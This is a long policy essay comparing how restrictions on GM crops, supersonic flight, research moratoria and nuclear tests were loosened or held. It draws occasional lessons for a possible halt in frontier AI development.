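Modified crops spread much further in the Americas than in Europe. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of them in 1996 and more than 200 million in 2023, mostly in the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada. Brazil had at first restricted the crops, as Europe did. A court blocked commercial planting in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled in modified soya seed from Argentina and planted it anyway. The seed cut their costs, and soya was one of Brazil's main exports. In 2003 the government allowed them to sell the illegal harvest, and in 2005 a new law legalised the crops.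 It took only seven years for the ban to undergo erosion, the weakening of a restriction through exemptions, non-enforcement, evasion or repeal.

Since the crops flourished wherever governments allowed them, Europe's restrictions must explain most of their absence from European fields. The restrictions therefore also did harm, some of it outside Europe. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) found that adopting the crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average, and by more in developing countries. Some African governments kept the crops out partly for fear of losing sales to Europe. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002, in part because of the risk to its exports.

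### What the 2026 regulation loosens

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without adding DNA from another species. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012, long after Europe wrote its law on modified organisms. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old law covered edited plants too. The Confédération paysanne brought the case, twenty years after its members destroyed the seed at Nérac.

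That victory led national governments to ask the Commission to study the effects of the ruling, which began the process that reversed it. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the old law did not suit edited plants. One of its reasons was that laboratories cannot distinguish some edited plants from natural mutants or from the products of ordinary breeding, as the preamble to the new law notes (European Parliament and Council, *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products*, 2026). Inspectors can test a cargo for transgenic maize, but for many edited plants they would have to rely on paperwork from the breeder.

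The regulation creates two categories of edited plant and leaves transgenic crops where they were.

| Kind of plant | What a company needs before selling it | Labels | Can a country ban cultivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1: edits that could arise in nature or ordinary breeding | A decision that the plant meets the criteria | Seed only | No |
| Category 2: larger or more complex edits | Risk assessment and authorisation, with some simpler data requirements | Seed and food | Yes |
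| Transgenic | Full risk assessment and authorisation, as before | Seed and food | Yes |

To qualify a plant for category 1 by editing its existing DNA, a breeder may delete any amount of DNA but may replace or insert no more than 20 chemical letters at any one place. Each stretch that codes for a protein may have up to three such changes. Under certain conditions, a breeder may also insert longer sequences from plants that could cross with the crop. The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, with six copies, is allowed three times as many as a plant with two.

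A plant cannot enter category 1, however small the edit, if it tolerates herbicide or makes a known insecticide, the two traits that made transgenic crops successful in the Americas. Organic farmers may not use either category of edited plant, although they will not lose their organic status over accidental traces of category 1 plants. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), seed bags must carry a category 1 label and a public database will list the varieties, so farmers will know when they are planting edited crops, but consumers will not know when they are eating them. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, add that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no route to approval.

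According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for applicants.

Farmers and food companies pushed for the EU's rules on new genomic techniques. Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called Parliament's adoption of them a "landmark decision" in Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty organisations from across the food industry welcomed the approval after more than eight years of negotiation. Opponents were as angry as ever, and complained in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. But they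 were now defending the right to know about genetic changes that might have happened in nature, and it is harder to rally people around that than against putting a fish gene in a tomato.

### Booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on their way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a crack or a clap of thunder. This boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, not just when it passes the speed of sound. It reaches a strip of land roughly a mile wide for every thousand feet of altitude, or more than fifty miles wide at 60,000 feet. At the average American population density of 1970, a flight from New York to Los Angeles carrying fewer than 300 passengers would have exposed about eight million people to the boom.

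President Kennedy launched a programme to build a supersonic airliner in June 1963, partly to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to develop together. The government promised to pay at least three-quarters of the development cost. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, tested what the public would tolerate by having Air Force jets make eight sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City from February to July 1964, 1,253 in all. Windows broke and residents sued. Interviewers questioned nearly 3,000 people, and by the end about 27 percent said they could never learn to live with the booms.

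Supporters of supersonic flight could point out that almost three-quarters of the Oklahoma City residents surveyed thought they could live with sonic booms. But the city had thousands of aviation jobs, so its residents were likely to be more tolerant than most. Even a quarter of the people living under the country's main air routes would have been a huge number of angry voters.

In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which bought newspaper advertisements and collected accounts of cracked plaster and frightened animals. Environmental groups joined the campaign, and some scientists warned that exhaust from a large supersonic fleet would damage the ozone layer. Senator William Proxmire objected mainly to the federal subsidy. President Richard Nixon wanted the aircraft, but in March 1971 the House narrowly voted to end its funding and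 the Senate agreed by 51 to 46.

In May the House reversed itself and voted to restore funding for the supersonic airliner. By then Boeing had begun to dismiss staff and break up the project, and its chairman said that starting again would cost at least $500 million. The Senate refused to restore the money, this time by 58 to 37. Two months of interruption had made the programme much harder to revive, just as cancelled orders did for American reactors. But Congress had only ended a subsidy, and Boeing decided not to continue with its own money, though it could have.

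### Fifty-three years of flying slower

The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over U.S. land took effect in April 1973. Aerospace America attributes it to complaints about annoyance and damage from military sonic booms, and Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, points to opinion surveys about noise. The FAA's own explanation, which it repeats in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), is that researchers had not identified an acceptable level of boom and nobody could reliably monitor or control one in flight. The agency therefore banned supersonic speed instead of the noise itself, while noting that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

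Supersonic airliners would probably have been rare over the United States even without the ban on overland supersonic flight, because Concorde struggled commercially even where the ban didn't apply. The American rule allowed airliners to fly supersonic over the Atlantic as long as their booms didn't reach the coast. Concorde flew there from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747 and could barely cover its costs between London and New York, the best route available to it. British Airways and Air France were the only airlines that ever owned any, with 14 aircraft between them. Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the FAA finished its rule, though they knew that a ban was likely. Losing the overland routes did shrink the market and make the economics worse.

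The FAA's regulation limiting supersonic flight lasted 53 years, although the agency could have repealed it at any time without asking Congress. The FAA proposed airport noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994 for more research. It faced little pressure to do more because, for most of those 53 years, no company had a supersonic aircraft it wanted to fly.

### The repeal under way

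That changed when start-ups began designing new supersonic jets in the 2000s and 2010s. The best known today is Boom Supersonic, which flew a small test aircraft past the speed of sound in January 2025 and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. The flight relied on an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock waves from a high aircraft bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, usually below about Mach 1.3, the shock waves can turn back up before reaching the ground.

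On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The FAA proposed its rule on 30 June 2026, concluding that the ban was "outdated and no longer appropriate" (quoted in Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). Under the proposal, an airline could fly supersonically over land if it first showed that its booms would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, compared with about 2 for Concorde's. Once the FAA accepted the evidence, the airline would not need permission for each flight.

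The public could comment on the FAA's proposed rule until 17 August. The FAA planned a second proposal for later in the year, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), and the president's deadline for final noise standards is June 2027. The 1973 ban binds airlines until a final rule replaces it. In March 2026 the House passed a bill requiring the FAA to allow boomless flights, but the Senate had yet to pass it, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). A law would matter because a later administration could reverse the FAA's rule as easily as this one is reversing the ban.

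The evidence behind the new limit is fairly thin. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the FAA relied largely on existing data and statements from manufacturers. *The FAA’s Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the Sierra Club and the legal group Earthjustice asked the agency to drop the plan, and that specialists in aircraft noise said pressure is the wrong thing to measure because it does not capture how loud or annoying a boom is. The FAA has not run anything like the Oklahoma City tests with the new aircraft, so nobody knows how people would react to hearing them every day.

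The expected gains are uncertain too. The FAA could quantify only about $2.4 million in savings, from processing fewer applications for special permission. Maharishi's report mentions a three-hour trip from New York to London, a route that is almost entirely over water and that Concorde flew for decades under the existing ban.

### Why so few people fought the limits

In both cases, the companies that lost could make money elsewhere. Monsanto sold its seed across the Americas, and Boeing had the 747. The public lost little that it already had, and substitutes gave it most of the same benefit. Conventional seed served most European farmers nearly as well as modified seed would have. An ordinary jet takes more than twice as long as Concorde did, but tickets were so much cheaper that most passengers never considered Concorde.

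The coalitions for change differed between Europe and America. Europe's included farmers and plant breeders who wanted to use the new seed at home, and it took eight years to win over national governments and the European Parliament. In America, a few companies had the support of a president who wanted the country to lead in aviation and could act through an agency. Neither coalition asked people to accept the product they had rejected. Transgenic crops still face the full European approval procedure, and an airliner as loud as Concorde still could not legally fly at supersonic speed over American land. Politicians could therefore loosen the rules without telling the old protesters that they had been wrong.

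The limits on modified crops and supersonic flight were open to challenge because they targeted a proxy for the harm, a breeding method in one case and a speed in the other. Once someone produced an edited plant with no foreign DNA, or a supersonic flight with no audible boom, the rule looked outdated even to some people who had thought it reasonable. A halt in frontier AI that relied on a compute limit would have a similar weakness, because critics could point to large models that seemed harmless.

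Neither restriction stopped research. European biologists kept editing plants in their laboratories and NASA kept working on quieter supersonic aircraft, and the resulting crops and aircraft designs reopened debate over the limits. A halt in frontier AI would target development itself, which would slow a similar comeback, but only if governments could persuade or compel researchers to stop.

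## Why did some research moratoria end within years while others held?

Scientists, governments and ethics committees have sometimes stopped research itself, whereas the limits on modified crops and supersonic flight did not. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett distinguished moratoria that ended quickly from those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short moratoria were the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on making viruses more dangerous, and his examples of lasting bans were those on human cloning and the editing of human embryos.

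One explanation is that a pause ends when scientists control it and can say what would make the work safe, and lasts when the objection is moral and no large industry wants the work to resume. This fits the most famous cases but fits several others poorly, and one of Barnett's short pauses has since returned as a ban.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. By 1973 biologists could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so some researchers feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread.

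In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk. They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the recombinant DNA technique.

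Nobody had the power to enforce the 1974 request to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and most of them agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules, which ended the pause after seven months.

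The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976 that matched precautions to the suspected danger. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some also required a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

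The NIH then loosened its rules quickly. It made a general revision in 1978, weakened containment requirements in January and November 1980, and in July 1981 exempted work with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80 percent of studies used (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). No experiment had caused the feared harm. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee refused, but it relaxed the guidelines again the next year.

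Scientists kept control of this process partly because none of the bills introduced in Congress between 1976 and 1979, at least twelve in all, became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a statute. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate the research it pays for. He had a point, since the people judging the danger wanted to do the experiments. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria.

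Anyone who broke the rules risked losing federal money. In 1980 the American doctor Martin Cline tried gene transfer on patients in Italy and Israel. He was censured for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a separate pause. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, distrusted the universities, and on 7 July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the council stopped the research for several months. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how a board of ordinary citizens spent five months cross-examining experts on both sides. The board recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

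The guidelines are still in force after fifty years. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but cut paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Its defenders say it shows which natural strains to watch and helps design vaccines, while its critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that two groups made headlines in 2012 for altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for a year.

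The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security. The government only asked researchers who already had grants or used private money to stop.

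The US pause on funding gain-of-function research was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do in less than a year. It took more than three. On 19 December 2017, the health department issued a framework for reviewing each risky proposal before funding it, and NIH lifted the pause the same day (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, NIH, 2017). Some laboratories were relieved and planned to resume, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Others thought the experiments were still more dangerous than beneficial. The pause had also been only partial. NIH's director, Francis Collins, acknowledged in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that his agency had kept funding some of this work.

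After Covid-19 emerged, some people suspected that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. A leak remains unproven, but the suspicion turned a dispute among virologists into a national political issue. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan laboratory, lost its federal funding in 2024 over failures in monitoring and reporting. In January 2025 the health department barred it from federal awards for five years.

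The Biden administration had written stricter review rules, due to start on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered their replacement the day before. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also told agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was complete. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their grants immediately and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the new policy, and Reason (2025) reported that critics of the research were losing hope of real restrictions.

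A US policy issued in July 2026 prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research instead of merely reviewing it. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition. Agencies were due to implement it in mid-November. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that forty projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

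Microbiologists want the US government to narrow its policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research. Their professional society warns that the policy's broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, says that essential medical products are still allowed. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who had welcomed the 2014 pause, thinks the wording could be either too loose or too strict.

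A later president could withdraw the ban, and it stops only federal funding for the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety law and that federal rules mostly do not cover privately funded work. A company with its own laboratory could probably still do some experiments that a university now cannot.

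### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. In June his bioethics commission judged that trying to clone a child was unacceptable "at this time", mainly because it was unsafe, and recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

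Congress never passed a ban on cloning people. The House voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but that version also outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, which too many senators wanted to keep legal. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, said that anyone trying to clone a person would need its permission, which it would not give. Britain made cloning a person a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison, under a law with no expiry date. Dozens of other countries have also banned it.

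Hardly anyone has fought to lift the bans on human reproductive cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. A few fertility doctors made similar claims. No scientist has confirmed a cloned human birth.

Bans only partly explain why human cloning has not happened, since it has not appeared even in places with no specific law against it. Cloning also has a high failure rate. Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a Shanghai team that cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. Parents who wanted a cloned child would have to accept many miscarriages and perhaps deformed children, and infertile couples already had IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Cloned pets are legal and sell for about $50,000 a dog, so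 people do buy cloning where they can tolerate the failures. Moral disgust may well have stopped researchers from improving the technique for humans, but weak demand makes human cloning poor evidence that a ban can hold against strong temptation.

### Edited embryos

Editing an embryo's DNA changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the change on to their own children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this plausible after 2012. At a 2015 summit, scientists from several countries said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed to it.

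A 1997 European convention forbids deliberate changes to the DNA that people inherit. In the United States, a clause in the annual spending law has stopped the FDA from considering applications to make such changes in embryos since the end of 2015. The clause expires every year, and Congress keeps renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none that expressly allowed them.

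He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and he tried to copy a natural mutation that disables CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. Neither girl received that mutation, and the editing seems to have affected their cells unevenly. The medical need was slight, because clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child.

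Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. A third edited child had been born by then. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The existing limit did not prevent the first violation, but the punishment seems to have deterred imitators, since nobody has publicly confirmed another birth.

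Companies began to test the limit in 2025. Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie helped found in New York, wants to correct mutations that cause serious disease. Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase. It promised to establish safety before attempting a pregnancy, though it reportedly looked at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. A third start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has talked about eventually enhancing children. None of the three had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

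In May 2025 the existing gene-therapy industry's main trade group joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year international moratorium on embryo editing. Its members treat patients who are already ill, and a scandal over designer babies could damage public trust in them. Most couples with a known genetic disease can use embryo screening to have an unaffected child, so few patients clearly need what the embryo-editing start-ups are developing.

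Britain loosened a closely related ban in 2015, when Parliament allowed clinics to combine the parents' DNA with a donor's mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a little DNA. The procedure can spare children fatal inherited diseases, and girls born from it can pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. Doctors in Newcastle reported eight healthy babies in 2025. Religious critics opposed the change, but members of parliament could see that a small group of patients had no other treatment that would give them a healthy, genetically related child.

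### Two cancelled geoengineering tests

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1 to 10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Opponents fear it could disrupt rainfall, cause conflict between countries and provide an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to prevent geoengineering, except for small, controlled experiments, until science and regulation could justify it. The request was not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

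In September 2011 a British project called SPICE announced that it would pump water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon. The water could not have affected the climate. Press coverage was hostile, and on 26 September the project postponed the test to consult the public. The same day ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter against it, which more than fifty groups eventually signed. The team cancelled the test in 2012.

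Harrison thinks a conflict of interest mattered more than the letter. Some people involved had applied for a patent on a similar balloon, and Matthew Watson, the lead scientist, gave this as a reason for cancelling. The sociologist Jack Stilgoe, who studied the project, also describes the cancellation as the team's own decision. The dates support these accounts, since the postponement came before the letter could have had much effect. But the organisers had expected opposition when they postponed, and a patent on a hose and balloon would hardly have stopped an uncontroversial engineering test. Harrison estimates that public pressure made the cancellation only 10 to 30 percentage points more likely.

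The evidence of public influence is better for SCoPEx, a Harvard project that hoped to release a small amount of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would have carried no dust. In February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. About a month later, the project's own advisory committee recommended postponing it until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. No patent dispute explains the decision. Harrison puts the effect of public pressure at 30 to 60 percentage points, which is a guess, but a reasonable one given the timing.

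The researchers accepted these decisions, so nobody had to punish them. Others ignored the norm. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", released a few grams of sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022. Mexico's government responded the next January by announcing a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

Local politicians can now stop a geoengineering test even if its risks are trivial. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, ended a University of Washington experiment that sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no significant danger. Florida banned geoengineering in 2025. But funding for geoengineering has begun to arrive. That same year a British government agency committed about £57 million to a research programme that includes small outdoor tests, and Stardust, a start-up,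 raised $60 million. The informal limit has held back large outdoor experiments for more than a decade, but it may not last another decade.

### Infecting volunteers

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. Countries require approval from ethics committees rather than banning these trials in general. Such approval became standard after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Committees usually want the disease to be curable or rarely harmful to healthy young adults, and they want volunteers to give informed consent and be closely monitored. Researchers who skipped approval would risk losing their funding and careers, and possibly being prosecuted.

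AI Impacts counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. A later review by Adams-Phipps and colleagues found 308 since 1980, with about 15,000 participants and no deaths. Challenge trials are therefore more common than their reputation suggests, though still a tiny share of medical research. In 2016, the FDA approved a cholera vaccine largely on evidence from one challenge trial.

Covid-19 tested the caution about challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. More than 30,000 people volunteered through 1Day Sooner, a group campaigning for such trials, but the first covid challenge trial infected its first volunteer in March 2021, three months after Britain had begun vaccinating the public. AI Impacts argues that earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. That is uncertain, because ordinary trials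 went unusually fast while the virus was widespread, and laboratories needed months to prepare a suitable dose of the virus. Vaccine companies had little to gain from taking the risk, since governments had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses.

### Who controlled the limits, and what could end them

The cases differ in who could lift the limit and in what would have satisfied them.

| Limit | Who could lift it | Condition for lifting it | Result |
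|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists, then NIH | Better evidence or containment | Lifted in seven months |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 | City council | A citizens' review | Lifted in seven months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Federal government | A new policy | Lifted after three years |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Federal government | A new policy | Replaced by a funding ban |
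| Human cloning | Legislatures | Usually none | Holding |
| Edited embryos | Legislatures | Usually none in law | Holding, with one known violator |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Universities and governments | Public consultation or better rules | Weakening |
| Challenge trials | Ethics committees | Low risk, judged case by case | Uncommon but allowed |

The Cambridge pause counts against the idea that a pause can end only if scientists are in charge. A hostile council imposed it and lay people reviewed it, yet it ended as quickly as the biologists' own pause. The citizens had to decide by a set date whether the proposed containment was good enough, a question that experts could help them answer.

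The federal pauses on virus research are a bigger problem for this explanation. Both were to last until the government had a new policy, but neither specified what that policy had to be. The first policy let the research resume, while the second prohibited much of it. Between the two pauses, there was a pandemic and a change of president, and scientists lost much of their influence over the outcome. The objection was still mainly about safety, so if the explanation were right, the second pause should have been easy to lift.

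Moral objections have also given way. Many religious leaders and some prominent scientists condemned IVF in the 1970s, when no industry supported it. From 1975 the American government would not fund IVF research without approval from a special ethics board, and after 1980 there was no board to give it. That funding halt lasted until 1993. Private clinics opened anyway because infertile couples were willing to pay, and the birth of healthy babies weakened the moral case against IVF. Mitochondrial donation in Britain followed a similar path on a much smaller scale.

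A better predictor may be whether researchers can gather evidence of safety while the limit is in force. After Asilomar, biologists ran thousands of contained experiments, and each uneventful year made the strict rules harder to defend. Embryo editing is harder to test, because nobody can fully establish that an edited embryo will grow into a healthy adult without letting one grow up. Geoengineering has a milder version of this problem. AI Impacts points out that opponents cite the lack of safety evidence while opposing even small tests that might supply some. Challenge trials fit the pattern less well, since decades of good results have made ethics committees only slightly more willing to approve them.

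The absence of an industry is hard to treat as an independent reason that a moratorium held, because a restriction can prevent an industry from forming. Genentech was founded after the recombinant DNA pause had ended, while embryo-editing companies have struggled to attract investors to a product they cannot legally sell in most rich countries. A halt in frontier AI would come too late to prevent an industry from forming, because the companies already exist and have customers.

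## When did an international agreement make a ban last?

Scientists can avoid national limits on research by going abroad. Martin Cline took his gene-transfer experiment to Italy and Israel, and the embryo-editing company Preventive reportedly looked at the United Arab Emirates. An international agreement can prevent this, but only if each government believes the others are complying, and no world police force exists to make them comply. Between 1963 and 1987, governments agreed to limit nuclear tests, biological weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The limits on tests and chemicals mostly worked, but the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

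### Fallout and the pause of 1958

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. The fallout, or radioactive dust, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists found that milk and babies' teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones. American support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, but that a government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that the fallout may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

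President Eisenhower was interested in a nuclear test ban partly for the sake of appearances. He complained in 1954 that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His atomic energy chief and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop on its own, which put Eisenhower under great pressure to respond. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer. According to Burr and Montford, they concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton and nine out of ten underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries rushed through more tests that autumn and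 then stopped.

The pause in nuclear testing had no treaty, inspectors or penalties behind it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Hopes of a treaty at that May's Paris summit ended when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Commanders on both sides were pressing to test again, and Khrushchev let his resume on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric ones the next spring. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962.

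The informal pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years, though nobody could enforce it. A large test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started in secret while their government was still observing the pause, which gave them a head start. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

### Why the narrower ban held

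Negotiators spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on underground ones, which can look like small earthquakes on a distant seismometer. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to check a sample of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year and later for 8 to 10, and Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev offered two or three. He regarded inspectors as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had hoped inspections would open up Soviet society. American data from 1959 also made tests seem harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they were, which gave opponents of a ban another argument.

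After the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, they settled for banning the nuclear tests they could detect without inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A test in the atmosphere can be detected from outside the country because its debris drifts across borders and aircraft can collect it. The treaty has no end date, though a country can withdraw on three months' notice.

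The 1963 test ban treaty made cheating easy to detect and left little reason to cheat. Weapons designers could learn most of what they needed from underground tests, though these cost more. The American military chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, accepted it once Kennedy agreed to their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both arsenals develop by making such tests routine. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, and no country is known to have done so since.

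The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has held for more than sixty years among its main parties. It stopped the fallout from their nuclear tests, but they kept developing the weapons. Public alarm faded once the fallout did, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a full test ban. A deal on AI could go the same way if it dealt with the harms that voters notice most but left companies free to build more capable models.

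### The test ban that never took legal effect

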